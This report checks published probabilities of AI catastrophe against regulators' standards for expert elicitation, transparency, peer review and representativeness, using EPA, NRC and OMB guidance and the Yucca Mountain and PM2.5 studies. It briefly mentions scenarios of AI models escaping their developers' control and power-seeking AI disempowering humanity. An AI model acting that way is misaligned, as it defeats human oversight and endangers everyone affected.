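# Whether published probabilities of AI catastrophe meet regulators' standards for expert judgment

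## What probabilities of AI catastrophe have been published, and why does their quality matter to regulators?

A probability of AI catastrophe is someone's estimate, usually a percentage, of how likely AI is to cause a very large harm, up to and including human extinction. AI researchers, forecasters and heads of AI companies have published such estimates, known informally as p(doom), short for "probability of doom". People also cite them in arguments about government policy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) accept that AI would be among society's top priorities if the chance of extinction really were 10% over a few decades, but they argue that nobody can support a figure like that.

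Regulators of air pollution, nuclear waste and food safety often have to act on questions that data can't settle, and over the years they have written down what an expert's probability needs before they can base a public decision on it. Four conditions come out of that practice. Someone must have obtained the judgments by a planned procedure (elicitation), outsiders must be able to inspect the reasoning (transparency), independent specialists must have examined the work (peer review), and the people consulted must cover the relevant disciplines and the range of credible views (representativeness). This report checks the published AI probabilities against those conditions. It examines how people produced the numbers and offers no estimate of its own. A number can fail all four conditions and still be close to the truth.

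### Probability without a record

Most everyday probabilities come from counting past events. An insurer, for example, estimates a driver's accident risk from the past accidents of similar drivers. When an event is too rare to count, theory can sometimes help. Nobody has recorded a giant asteroid hitting the Earth, but scientists can use physics to extrapolate from thousands of observed small impacts to the frequency of large ones. There is no such record for AI catastrophe on the scale of extinction, and no accepted theory of how technology and politics will develop that could be used to estimate its probability.

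That leaves subjective probability, a number from 0 to 1 (or a percentage) stating how likely a person judges an event to be, whether or not frequency data exist. Such probabilities are common. A surgeon who gives a patient a one in ten chance of complications relies partly on the hospital's records and partly on their own assessment of the patient. But the number alone doesn't show how much of it comes from records and how much from judgment.

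*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses a die to show how a single probability combines randomness with ignorance. Someone has seen three of the die's six sides, one with a star and two blank, and has to estimate the chance that the next roll shows a star. The sides already seen suggest 1/3. But there is firm evidence for only one star among six sides, which supports a confidence of just 1/6, and the chance could be as high as 4/6 if all three unseen sides have stars. The roll is random, but the range from 1/6 to 4/6 comes from not knowing what is on the unseen sides.

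Lohn argues that with AI, ignorance is much the larger part. To separate the two, Lohn splits an expert's view into three shares that add up to one: certainty that the catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. An expert who answers "25%" might hold shares of 0.25, 0.75 and 0, which is a settled view that the catastrophe probably won't happen. Another might hold 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996. That expert knows almost nothing either way, but also answers "25%" because the little evidence they have splits one to three. A regulator would want to treat these two experts very differently but can't tell them apart from the percentage alone.

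Expert judgment is any opinion an expert gives on a technical question, however it was obtained. Expert elicitation is a planned, documented procedure for obtaining experts' judgments as probabilities. A scientist who names a percentage when a radio presenter asks for one has given an expert judgment. To elicit the same scientist's view, an analyst would fix the wording of the question beforehand, define the event and the date, go through the evidence on both sides, warn the scientist about common biases, and record the reasons along with the number. The scientist might well give the same percentage, but other people could then see the reasoning behind it.

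### Extinction and lesser catastrophes

The event also needs a precise definition. Extinction means that every human dies. Existential catastrophe usually includes extinction as well as outcomes that people survive but never recover from, such as permanently losing control over their own future to AI systems. Under that definition, extinction can't be more probable than existential catastrophe for the same cause and date.

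Lawmakers have set a far lower threshold. Under the AI bill described below, a risk is large enough if it involves the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. The whole human population is about 160 million times larger than 50 people. Someone could consistently think that an AI-assisted attack on the smaller scale is quite likely within a few years and that the probability of extinction is well under 1%. Since "catastrophe" covers this whole range, a regulator can learn very little from a percentage without a stated threshold.

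### Four kinds of published estimate

Published probabilities of AI catastrophe come from four kinds of exercise. One is the survey, in which researchers ask a large group the same questions and report the spread of answers. Katja Grace and colleagues ran a prominent survey in 2023 and received replies from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences.

In tournaments and standing panels, fewer people each do more work. The Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022. AI experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly on short-run geopolitical questions) spent months making forecasts and trying to change each other's minds.

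Individual statements are probabilities that well-known people give in interviews, talks and essays. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for work on neural networks, gave one on BBC radio that December.

The last kind is the decomposed model, in which an author splits a scenario into steps, gives each step a probability and combines them. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith did this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which follows six steps from the building of capable AI systems to the permanent disempowerment of humanity.

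| Kind of estimate | Whose number | The event | By when | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | AI researchers, median (Grace and colleagues) | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No date | 5% |
| Tournament | Superforecasters, median | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 0.38% |
| Tournament | AI experts, median | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 3% |
| Individual statement | Hinton | Extinction caused by AI | Within about thirty years | 10–20% |
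| Decomposed model | Carlsmith | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | 2070 | About 5%, later raised to more than 10% |

The top of Hinton's range is about fifty times the superforecasters' median. Some of that gap comes from differences in the questions, since the events and dates vary from row to row, but not all of it. The two groups in the tournament answered the same question, and their medians still differ by a factor of eight. Lohn also cites a study in which a "skeptic" group gave 0.1% and a "concerned" group gave 25%, a 250-fold difference. Lohn's brief criticizes loose terms, yet it first presents the 25% as the chance of an existential catastrophe and some pages later as the chance of extinction. The same confusion could surely occur in a minister's briefing note.

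### Private choices and public rules

A rough number is good enough for many purposes. A student who puts the danger at 10% may switch to safety research, a donor may fund it, and a company may hold back a product. Each acts on a personal hunch, mostly bears the consequences themselves, and can change course next year without explaining why. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this use of forecasts but object to their use in public policy, where the person acting on the number imposes the consequences on other people.

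A rule might prohibit developers from releasing powerful models openly for anyone to download and modify. Any benefit would be shared by everyone, but the burden would fall on the start-ups, universities and hobbyists who would have used the models, and they are entitled to ask why they should bear it. If the regulator cites a famous scientist who said 10%, they can cite a group of trained forecasters who said 0.38%. The regulator then has to explain why one number deserves more weight than the other, which requires a record of how the experts reached their estimates.

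The gap between the estimates can also determine whether a rule is worth adopting. Suppose a rule costs $200 million and eliminates the risk of a $10 billion disaster (both dollar figures are invented). If the disaster has a 5% chance, the rule prevents an expected loss of $500 million, which is more than it costs. If the chance is 0.38%, the expected loss is $38 million, and the rule costs more than five times what it saves.

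With about eight billion lives at stake, even a 0.38% probability of extinction amounts to an expected loss of some 30 million people. A low estimate therefore doesn't settle the policy argument in favour of doing nothing, and one might argue that so large an expected loss justifies nearly any precaution, whatever the exact probability. But the same multiplication would justify nearly any measure against nearly any danger to which somebody had attached a small percentage, so the regulator still has to show that the 0.38% has a basis.

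In the United States, the law requires agencies to give these reasons. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, a court can strike down an agency's rule as "arbitrary" or "capricious". In a 1983 case about airbags and automatic seatbelts, the Supreme Court held that an agency must show a rational connection between the facts it found and the choice it made. But in a nuclear waste case the same year, the Court held that judges should generally be most deferential when an agency makes predictions, within its own expertise, at the frontiers of science. An agency that carefully consulted its experts on a question nobody can settle therefore has a fair chance of having its decision upheld.

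### A bill that would put the question to a judge

A draft federal law would remove that allowance for the most serious decision in AI regulation, whether to block a model. In October 2026 Politico published the confidential draft, which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had been circulating in the US Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government could block a model's release or use only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent and passed the threshold of 50 people or $1 billion. The risk would also have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Department of Commerce would have to petition a federal court for the order.

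*Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the 37-page text would let a single court in Washington suspend a model for an initial 45 days. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) points out that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the Commerce Department or to the independent evaluators who test the developers' models. The court would also have to consider the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not also require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model alone.

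None of the percentages in the table would be enough to win such a petition. They are about AI in general over decades, while the judge would be asking about one model, the near future and a harm that could be many millions of times smaller than extinction. Commerce would need evidence about that particular model, some of it from tests. But using a test result to conclude that people are about to die is a prediction, and for a harm that has never happened, that prediction will rely on expert judgment. The developer's lawyers would then ask questions that roughly match the four conditions: who the experts were, how Commerce chose them, exactly what it asked them and whether anyone outside had checked the answers.

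The main dispute over Anthropic's draft bill is how strong the government's proof must be. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a defense of the courts' role by Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs. Cimino argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and open to abuse, so courts should apply a meaningful standard, but one low enough that the government can use the power when it needs to. He compared this to how urgent workplace and chemical hazards reach the courts today. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI policy, rejects the comparison because mistakes with frontier AI may be impossible to undo. He wants the government to take a model down first and argue about it afterwards. The choice determines who suffers from a poor estimate. If Commerce must prove its case first, the model stays on the market when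 the evidence is weak. Under Mowshowitz's approach, the model goes offline even if the initial evidence is weak, and the developer has to go to court.

The leaked draft had no sponsor or bill number. Within days of the leak, Cimino promised to revise its wording on overriding state laws and said it was probably time to re-evaluate the risk thresholds too. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on December 7, 2026 that the document fell short of a formal bill and was written after some congressional offices asked for language. He admitted that he had not read it. He also said that federal rules should mainly be a minimum that states may exceed. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026), lists measures that Amodei promised Anthropic would support,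 including compulsory testing and audits, evaluators with the same access as employees, and rules under which serious safety risks could delay or stop a model's release. Negotiations continue over how much proof such a rule should require, and who should have to provide it.

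## What do regulators ask of expert judgment before they rely on it?

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has used expert elicitation since the late 1970s, mainly for its air pollution rules. In 2005 it asked a task force of its own staff to study how to do this well, which led to EPA's *Expert Elicitation Task Force White Paper* (2011). The task force recommends seven practices:

1. Define the problem clearly.
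2. Structure it sensibly, for example by deciding whether to ask one broad question or several narrow ones.
3. Find suitable staff and suitable experts.
4. Write a protocol and train the experts.
5. Check the experts' answers for consistency.
6. Document the whole process clearly.
7. Arrange a peer review that suits the project.

The white paper isn't official EPA policy because, as the task force explains, EPA never formally asked outside groups for their views. The task force also warns against treating the practices as a rigid checklist, because every problem needs its own design.

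The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) needed similar advice in the 1990s, when the Department of Energy was studying Yucca Mountain in Nevada as a burial site for nuclear waste. Nobody can run a test that lasts thousands of years, so the NRC expected any licence application to rely partly on experts' opinions. *Branch Technical Position on the Use of Expert Elicitation* (Kotra, Lee and colleagues, 1996) describes nine steps that largely match EPA's practices. It suggests considering a formal elicitation when data cannot be obtained, when the uncertainty is large enough to affect the decision, or when several theories fit the same data. It also says that elicitation should supplement measurements. NRC staff had already criticized the Department of Energy for relying on elicitation too much, and worried that it could become an excuse for not collecting data.

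### Defining the question and preparing the experts

The first step is to write a question that every expert will understand in the same way. The EPA task force recommends imagining a clairvoyant who can see the whole future. A question is clear enough if the clairvoyant could answer it without asking what it means. "Will AI cause a catastrophe this century?" fails, because the clairvoyant would have to ask how many deaths make a catastrophe, and whether a terrorist attack planned with a chatbot's help counts. In an elicitation about ozone, analysts asking toxicologists about lung damage defined "mild" lesions as those that only an instrument such as an electron microscope could detect, and "moderate" ones as those visible to the naked eye.

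Experts should answer in numbers, because words are too vague. The engineer Granger Morgan asked senior members of the EPA's Science Advisory Board what probabilities they associated with "likely" and "not likely". The lowest probability members called "likely" varied by a factor of about 10,000, and the ranges for the two terms overlapped.

Analysts also have to decide whether to split the question into parts. To estimate deaths from a chemical, they might ask one specialist how much of it people absorb and another how many would die from that dose, so that each answers within their own expertise. But Morgan and Max Henrion, who wrote a standard textbook on uncertainty, found mixed evidence on whether this improves the answers, so the task force leaves the choice to the analysts.

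The analysts put all this into the elicitation protocol, the written script for the exercise. It explains the issue and the purpose, gives the exact question with every assumption the experts should make, and includes guidance on avoiding bias. The analysts also compile a briefing book of articles and data that covers every technically legitimate view, and the experts can add material, including unpublished results. The analysts then test the draft protocol on at least one specialist, ideally someone who won't be on the panel.

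The experts need training because expertise in a subject doesn't make someone good at judging probabilities. Morgan and Henrion collected 21 studies in which people gave ranges that they were 98% sure contained the right answer. The right answer should have fallen outside the range 2% of the time, but it did so between 5% and 55% of the time, depending on the study. Urging people to widen their ranges helped a little, and detailed feedback on their past answers helped more with some kinds of question.

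Several other biases on the task force's list matter for AI. People tend to start from any number they have just heard and adjust it too little. In one experiment, some participants learned that car accidents killed 50,000 people a year and others that electrocution killed 1,000. The two groups then gave different estimates for other causes of death. An AI researcher who has just read that a Nobel laureate puts the risk at 10–20% may be influenced in the same way. Some people also answer "50%" when they mean they have no idea. Experts may also have a job, an investment or a reputation that depends on the answer, which can sway them without their noticing.

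### The interview

The experts usually give their probabilities in private interviews, often in their own offices, with an analyst who follows the protocol. EPA divides the session into five phases:

- **Motivating.** The analyst builds rapport with the expert and explores any personal interest in the answer.
- **Structuring.** They go over exactly what the expert is estimating.
- **Conditioning.** The analyst gets the expert to think through the basis for the judgment and to watch for biases.
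- **Encoding.** The expert turns the judgment into a probability.
- **Verifying.** The analyst checks that the answers are consistent with one another.

One popular aid for encoding probabilities is a wheel with a spinner and a coloured wedge of adjustable size. The expert adjusts the wedge until the spinner seems as likely to land on it as the event is to happen, and the analyst reads the probability off the back. The wheel works much better for moderate probabilities than for tiny ones. The superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction would require a wedge of less than 1.5 degrees, too thin to judge by eye.

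Verification can catch simple mistakes, such as an expert giving extinction a 5% chance by 2070 but a 3% chance by 2100. The later figure can't be lower, because anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. Kotra and colleagues want the analysts to show each expert the results soon after the interview and ask whether anything needs changing. If the expert changes an answer, the record should include the reason.

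The EPA task force prefers face-to-face interviews but accepts telephone calls and written questionnaires, provided that every expert gets the same information in the same order. It sees an advantage in written answers, because experts may feel less pressure and think more carefully. A survey of AI researchers therefore doesn't fail just because it is a survey, but it has to do what an interviewer would otherwise do.

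### Choosing the experts

Kotra and colleagues give five criteria for panel members. Members should have the necessary knowledge, have shown that they can apply it, represent "a broad diversity of independent opinion and approaches", be willing to put their names publicly to their judgments, and be willing to disclose all potential conflicts of interest.

EPA's task force likewise wants experts who cover the range of credible views, and asks analysts to represent the relevant disciplines fairly. This is hard to do with a single selection method. For a pilot study of deaths from fine airborne particles, analysts counted publications to identify people who could nominate experts. This left too few candidates from toxicology and human clinical studies, so for the full study they also took nominations from a research institute. Publishing the selection method lets outsiders spot such gaps.

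These panels usually have fewer than a dozen members. In a survey of thousands, another problem is that the people who reply may differ from those who don't. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) says in its *Standards and Guidelines for Statistical Surveys* (2006) that if fewer than 80% of the people sampled for a federal survey respond, the agency should analyse whether the missing answers have biased the result.

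The documents differ on conflicts of interest. Kotra and colleagues ask experts to disclose them, while the EPA task force says that analysts should choose experts who don't have any. A researcher with shares in an AI company could join a panel under the NRC's approach after declaring them, but would probably be ruled out under EPA's. President Trump's May 2025 order on "gold standard science" hasn't settled which standard applies. The Treasury Department's *Tenets of Gold Standard Science* lists science "without conflicts of interest" as one of the order's requirements, whereas the White House's *OSTP Issues Agency Guidance for Gold Standard Science* (2025) describes the requirement as disclosing them. Disclosure is less strict and much easier for an outsider to check.

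Regulators also disagree about whether experts should be named. The NRC's criteria require experts to stand publicly behind their own judgments, while the EPA task force reports that specialists are still debating this. The risk analyst Roger Cooke holds that elicitation should follow the norms of science, so each judgment needs a named author who can answer for it. Others reply that experts will be less honest if they may have to defend an unpopular answer to colleagues or employers. This is a serious worry for AI, because an employee of an AI company who privately puts the risk at 30% has an obvious reason to give a lower number in public.

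Analysts often compromise by publishing the list of experts but labeling their answers only with code letters. Readers can then see who took part and how much the answers differed, but not who gave which answer. They therefore can't check whether the lowest answers came from people with money at stake unless the analysts report that separately.

### Recording and combining the answers

Kotra and colleagues want the record to show "what was done, why, and by whom". It should include each expert's answer, reasoning and evidence, and separate what the expert said from anything the analysts later did to the numbers. If the analysts combine the answers, readers should be able to trace how much each expert affected the result. When experts disagree widely, the analysts should ask them to comment on the opposing views, and report the views separately if the disagreement persists.

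EPA's task force is wary of combining experts' answers at all. It suggests that an average may make sense when the experts differ by less than each one's own uncertainty. When they disagree because they see the problem in fundamentally different ways, the average may represent nobody's view. For example, Lohn cites probabilities of 0.1% for a "skeptic" group and 25% for a "concerned" group. The skeptics would think the average, about 12.5%, was far too high, and the concerned group would think it was half the true risk. The task force also cites researcher David Keith's warning that the share of experts who hold a view isn't the probability that the view is correct. If 5% of AI researchers are certain of doom and the rest are certain of safety, that doesn't make the risk 5%.

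The European Food Safety Authority is more willing to combine experts' judgments. Its *Guidance on Expert Knowledge Elicitation in Food and Feed Safety Risk Assessment* (2014) describes three methods in detail. In the Sheffield method, experts write down their own judgments, discuss them with a facilitator and agree on a single answer. Cooke's method weights each expert by their performance on seed questions, whose answers the analysts already know. In a Delphi study, experts revise their answers over several anonymous rounds after seeing what the others said and why. The guidance also divides the work among separate groups so that the people who need the answer don't run the elicitation.

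These methods can give different results from the same experts, and researchers don't agree on which is best. Cooke found that his weights beat a simple average. Other researchers have argued that a simple average often does just as well, and good seed questions take a lot of time to write. A fair test of an AI estimate therefore can't require one particular method, but it can require publication of the experts' individual answers so that readers can try other methods.

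The record should also allow someone else to repeat the work. OMB's information quality guidelines (2002) require influential information to be transparent enough that independent analysts who apply the same methods to the same data would get similar results. An elicitation can pass that test if the analysts publish all the experts' answers and the calculations. For risks to health and safety, the guidelines also tell agencies to adopt or adapt a standard from drinking water law, under which they report a central estimate, upper and lower bounds, and each significant uncertainty.

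Recent guidance from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP, 2025) uses a more demanding definition, calling science reproducible when separate teams can test the same hypothesis in several different ways and keep reaching the same conclusion. A probability of human extinction by 2100 can't pass such a test in time to be useful. The nearest substitute would be for a second team to put the same question to a new panel. A similar number would show that the procedure is stable, though both panels could still be wrong.

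### Outside review

The EPA task force says peer reviewers should judge whether the protocol was adequate and whether the analysts followed it professionally and objectively, but not whether the experts' probabilities are right. A reviewer who replaced an expert's 5% with 1% would be adding another opinion, without the training or interview the expert had.

OMB's *Final Information Quality Bulletin for Peer Review* (2004) requires agencies to have qualified specialists review influential scientific information before releasing it. The reviewers can't have helped to produce the work, and the agency must publish their names and their report, though it doesn't have to say who made each comment. Stricter rules apply to a scientific assessment that could have an impact of more than $500 million in a year, or that is novel, controversial or likely to set a precedent. The agency must then also publish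 a written response explaining where it agrees or disagrees with the reviewers. An official estimate of the probability that AI will kill everyone would surely fall under these stricter rules.

Under the 2002 guidelines, information that has passed formal, independent and external peer review is presumed objective unless a critic shows otherwise. But journals usually keep referees' names and reports private, so readers can't tell whether the referees examined the elicitation itself or only the statistics.

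### Binding rules and advice in late 2026

None of these documents binds a professor, a forecaster or a chief executive who publishes a probability. The American rules apply when a federal agency releases such a number as its own or relies on it for a decision.

For agencies, the OMB documents have the most force. Congress told OMB to write the guidelines in the Information Quality Act of 2000, so agencies have to follow them. Outsiders have little power to enforce them, because a federal appeals court held in 2006 that the Act gives private parties no legal right to accurate information. The peer review bulletin also creates no right enforceable in court, but a company suing over an AI rule could cite a missing review as evidence that the agency acted arbitrarily.

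The NRC and EPA documents are advice. The NRC's has some practical force because Kotra and colleagues warn that staff may ask for more information before accepting an elicitation that leaves out a step. In Europe, the general food law of 2002 requires risk assessments to be independent, objective and transparent, and the 2014 guidance explains how to meet those requirements when experts supply the numbers.

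*Executive Order 14192* (2025) directed OMB to revoke the Biden administration's 2023 revision of Circular A-4, the American guidance on cost-benefit analysis, and reinstate the September 2003 version. Robinson, a specialist in benefit-cost analysis at Harvard, confirms that the Trump administration rescinded the revision in January 2025. The 2003 version, which therefore applies again, requires a formal quantitative analysis of uncertainty for rules with an economic effect of more than $1 billion a year, and it recommends using experts to fill important gaps in the data. An AI rule above that threshold would need probability estimates.

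But the same order requires agencies to identify ten existing regulations to repeal for each new one and to offset the new costs. The Cato Institute's *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism* argues that this effectively replaces the benefit-cost test. If so, even an excellent estimate of the harm a rule would prevent might matter little. The order exempts national security regulations, which could include some rules on AI.

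The Federal Register's *Restoring Gold Standard Science* (2025) reproduces the May 23, 2025 order on gold standard science, which has nine requirements. Several of them, including transparency, unbiased peer review and openness about error and uncertainty, overlap with the older rules. Carlton Fields' *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, a law firm's summary, notes that agencies must hold their contractors to the same policies, so an agency couldn't avoid them by hiring a company to run an elicitation. The order doesn't cover the non-scientific parts of a decision, such as how much risk the public should accept.

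Under the order's rules on uncertainty, the choice between published estimates could decide whether an agency considers AI extinction risk at all. Another law firm's summary, Bergeson & Campbell's *President Signs EO to Restore Gold Standard for Science*, quotes a description of the order under which agencies must be open about "the assumptions and likelihood of scenarios used". The order also discourages agencies from relying on highly unlikely or overly precautionary scenarios, unless a law requires it or the scenario is otherwise pertinent to the decision. An official could argue that a 0.38% chance of extinction is highly unlikely and set it aside, but that would be much harder to argue of a 10% chance.

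### The checklist

The table lists the four conditions as items that an outsider can check. Where the documents disagree, it uses the less demanding version. It requires experts to disclose conflicts of interest but not to be free of them, and it allows coded answers.

| Condition | What to check | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | The question fixes the event, the threshold and the date | EPA |
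| Elicitation | The analysts wrote a protocol and tested it before the experts answered | EPA |
| Elicitation | The experts received balanced evidence and training in probability and bias | EPA; Kotra and colleagues |
| Elicitation | The analysts checked the answers and let the experts revise them | EPA; Kotra and colleagues |
| Transparency | The questions, assumptions and calculations are public, so others can repeat the work | OMB guidelines (2002) |
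| Transparency | Each expert's answer is public, under a name or a code | Kotra and colleagues |
| Transparency | The experts' reasons and evidence are public | Kotra and colleagues |
| Transparency | The public can see who the experts are and what conflicts of interest they have (for a large survey, totals by field and type of employer are enough) | Kotra and colleagues, adapted for surveys |
| Peer review | Qualified specialists reviewed the work before its release | OMB bulletin (2004) |
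| Peer review | The reviewers were independent of the people who did the work | OMB bulletin (2004) |
| Peer review | The reviewers examined how the analysts obtained the probabilities | EPA |
| Peer review | The review and the response to it are public | OMB bulletin (2004) |
| Representativeness | The criteria for choosing the experts are public | Kotra and colleagues |
| Representativeness | The experts cover the relevant disciplines | EPA |
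| Representativeness | The experts cover the range of credible views | EPA; Kotra and colleagues |
| Representativeness | Someone checked whether the people who answered differ from those who declined or dropped out | OMB survey standards (2006) |

An estimate meets a condition if it satisfies every item, partly meets it if it satisfies at least half but not all, and doesn't meet it if it satisfies fewer than half. An item counts only if there is public evidence for it, because a regulator can't defend a step that nobody can see. Analysts get credit for an item if they reached the same goal in another way and explained how. Items that can't apply to a particular kind of estimate aren't counted.

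No regulator uses this scoring rule, and it simplifies by giving every item the same weight. A badly worded question can ruin an elicitation, for example, while a missing pilot test may do no harm, so the reasons for a verdict matter more than the count.

Suppose a university tests a precisely worded question about an engineered pandemic, then emails it to 200 virologists, of whom 60 reply. It sends no briefing material and never contacts them again, so elicitation is partly met, with two items out of four. The university publishes its methods and the anonymous answers, along with totals by employer and declared conflicts of interest, but it didn't ask for reasons, so transparency gets three out of four. Peer review also gets three, because a journal's independent referees examine the questionnaire before publication but their reports stay private. The university explains how it chose the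 virologists, but it didn't consult specialists in public health or security, try to cover opposing views, or look into the 140 who never replied. Representativeness is therefore not met, with one item out of four.

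## Have regulators relied on expert probabilities for events with little or no record?

Regulators have relied on expert probabilities for events with little or no record. EPA's task force knew of at least five other federal agencies and international organizations that had carried out and used expert elicitations. Two American cases are especially well documented. One is about magma breaking into a nuclear waste repository, an event so unlikely that it may never happen. The other is about deaths from air pollution, which are common but impossible to count directly because doctors cannot tell which patients would have lived longer in cleaner air.

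### A volcano at Yucca Mountain

Perry and Youngs (2002), in *The Geologic Basis for Volcanic Hazard Assessment*, report three small episodes of volcanic activity within 50 km of Yucca Mountain during the Quaternary, roughly the last two million years. Three episodes are too few to give a reliable rate by counting. The Department of Energy still needed a probability, because magma rising through the planned repository could carry radioactive waste to the surface. Its contractor asked ten earth scientists how likely magma was to enter the repository in any one year during the next 10,000 years (Coppersmith and Perman, 1996, *Probabilistic Volcanic Hazard Analysis for Yucca Mountain, Nevada*).

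The organizers asked 22 earth scientists for nominations and ended up with more than 70 names. They invited 17 people, and 10 accepted. Three of those who declined cited potential conflicts of interest. Yet the panel included Bruce Crowe of Los Alamos National Laboratory, who had already published estimates of the same risk for the Yucca Mountain project. The organizers had sought some people who knew the region, but a critic could fairly ask whether Crowe was free to disagree with his own earlier work.

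The study took about 18 months. The experts attended four workshops, where scientists with rival interpretations presented their evidence, took two field trips to the local volcanoes, and received training in probability. The organizers rehearsed the interview with a member of their own team and then interviewed each expert for two days. They then told the experts which assumptions had affected the results most, and had them challenge one another's views before settling on final answers. Each expert signed a written account of their reasoning, which the report includes in full.

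Each expert specified a model rather than naming a single percentage for the whole event. The model divided the region into squares one kilometre across. For each square, it multiplied the expected number of volcanic events per year by the chance that a dike (a sheet of magma that cuts through rock) from an event there would reach the repository. Adding up the squares gave the annual probability. Experts who were unsure of an assumption, such as whether to count eruptions from the last million years or the last five million, gave each option a weight. The analysts then ran the calculation for every combination of options, so each expert ended up with a range of answers, some more probable than others.

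The analysts gave the ten experts equal weight. The results chapter of *Probabilistic Volcanic Hazard Analysis for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* puts the combined mean at 1.5 in 100 million per year, with a 90% range from 0.054 to 4.9 in 100 million. Over 10,000 years, the mean is about 1 in 6,700. The highest individual mean was about 20 times the lowest. The lowest came from Wendell Duffield, who relied mainly on the most recent eruptions and expected future ones to stay within a neighbouring valley. But differences between the experts made up only a third of the total uncertainty. The rest was the uncertainty each expressed about their own answers, and the largest part of that came from having so few past eruptions to study.

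The way the analysts combined the answers mattered. Under safety rules adopted in 2001, the Department could ignore any event with less than one chance in 10,000 over 10,000 years, or about 1 in 100 million per year. Six experts' means were above that threshold and four were below it, one by only 1%. The combined mean was above it, so the Department included volcanic activity in its safety assessment.

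To test whether ten other volcanologists would have given a similar answer, the analysts simulated 1,000 new panels by drawing ten names at random from the original ten, allowing repeats. The results changed little, so the analysts concluded that a repeat of the study would probably agree with the first. That conclusion holds only if the original ten were typical of their field. Part of the evidence that they were came from the experts themselves, who said they were representative when the organizers asked.

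The peer review was the study's weakest part because the reviewers belonged to the team that designed and ran the study. One of them was also the stand-in expert at the rehearsal. The study would therefore fail the checklist's requirement for independent reviewers. Observers from the NRC and the State of Nevada could attend the workshops and ask questions, which gave outsiders some chance to object. Years later, in 2004, an NRC advisory committee was still hearing alternative views on how likely volcanic activity was.

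The Department used the elicitation in its 2008 licence application. NRC staff concluded in 2014 that the repository would meet the safety requirements for the period after its closure. By then the government had stopped funding the project, and the NRC has never ruled on the licence. According to Coppersmith, nuclear facilities throughout the United States and in several other countries have since used the same elicitation process.

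### Deaths from fine particles

Fine particles, known as PM2.5, are less than 2.5 micrometres across, small enough to travel deep into the lungs. Long-term studies of large groups find higher death rates where the air contains more of these particles, but researchers have to separate the particles' effect from those of smoking, poverty and other pollutants. The answer mattered to EPA because avoided deaths made up 85–95% of the dollar benefits in its main studies of the Clean Air Act. In 2002 the National Research Council advised the agency to use formal elicitation of expert judgment where the data were limited or conflicting.

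EPA hired a consulting firm, Industrial Economics, to collect the experts' judgments. According to the firm's *Expanded Expert Judgment Assessment of the Concentration-Response Relationship* (2006), each expert estimated the percentage by which annual adult deaths would change if the average level of fine particles across the United States fell permanently by one microgram per cubic metre. Each gave a median and four other points, including a low figure that the true value had a 5% chance of falling below and a high figure that it had a 5% chance of exceeding.

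The team spent 16 months on the interview script, discussed a draft with more than 30 specialists and tested it on two EPA scientists. Twelve experts then took part: eight epidemiologists, three toxicologists and one specialist in medicine. They received more than a hundred studies on a CD, and each was interviewed for about eight hours. As they answered, software graphed their estimates and converted them into numbers of deaths, so they could see whether the implications were believable. At a workshop afterwards, the experts saw everyone's answers without names. Four made changes, but only one changed his estimate of the number of deaths.

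The twelve experts' median estimates ranged from a 0.7% to a 1.6% fall in deaths. Ten of the experts were at least 90% sure that fine particles cause deaths, and the other two put the probability at 70% and 35%.

The report charts each expert's answers separately, labeled A to L, showing the median, the middle half of the expert's range, and the 5% and 95% points. It shows two well-known epidemiological studies in the same format. Industrial Economics didn't combine the experts' answers into one official estimate because several reviewers of an earlier pilot study had objected to averaging. In almost every case, the experts' ranges were wider than the statistical margins in the most influential studies, because the experts also allowed for problems those margins leave out.

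The estimates in the charts aren't all directly comparable. Five experts built any doubt about whether particles cause deaths into their estimates. The other seven gave estimates that assumed particles do cause deaths, and stated the probability of that separately. Expert K, in the second group, thought it more likely than not that particles don't cause deaths, but K's box alone doesn't show this.

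Mansfield and Patil (2006), in *Peer Review of Expert Elicitation*, report that all six outside specialists who reviewed the study thought it was of high quality. But two wanted the panel to include someone skeptical of the link between particles and deaths. One reviewer, Granger Morgan, wasn't sure the experts had understood how to build their doubts about causation into their estimates. Another, Douglas Crawford-Brown, objected to using subjective judgment as the sole basis for describing uncertainty.

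A comparison with the pilot is less reassuring than the reviews, because two careful studies about two years apart gave noticeably different answers. In the pilot, in 2003 and 2004, five experts answered a similar question with medians between zero and 0.7%, so the highest answer in the pilot was the same as the lowest in the full study. Industrial Economics attributes most of the change to new research, but accepts that the choice of experts may have contributed.

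EPA used the results to supplement the epidemiology. The journal article on the study, *Expert Judgment Assessment of the Mortality Impact*, suggests that the number of avoided deaths was more uncertain than EPA's analyses had assumed, and could be larger. When the agency estimated the benefits of stricter ozone limits in 2008, it gave a range of figures, some based on published studies of particles and others on the twelve experts' judgments. It also included the elicitation in *Summary of Expert Opinions on the Existence of a Threshold* (2010), a collection of evidence on whether there is a level below which particles are harmless. Eleven of the twelve experts had not assumed such a level.

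### Collapsing ice sheets

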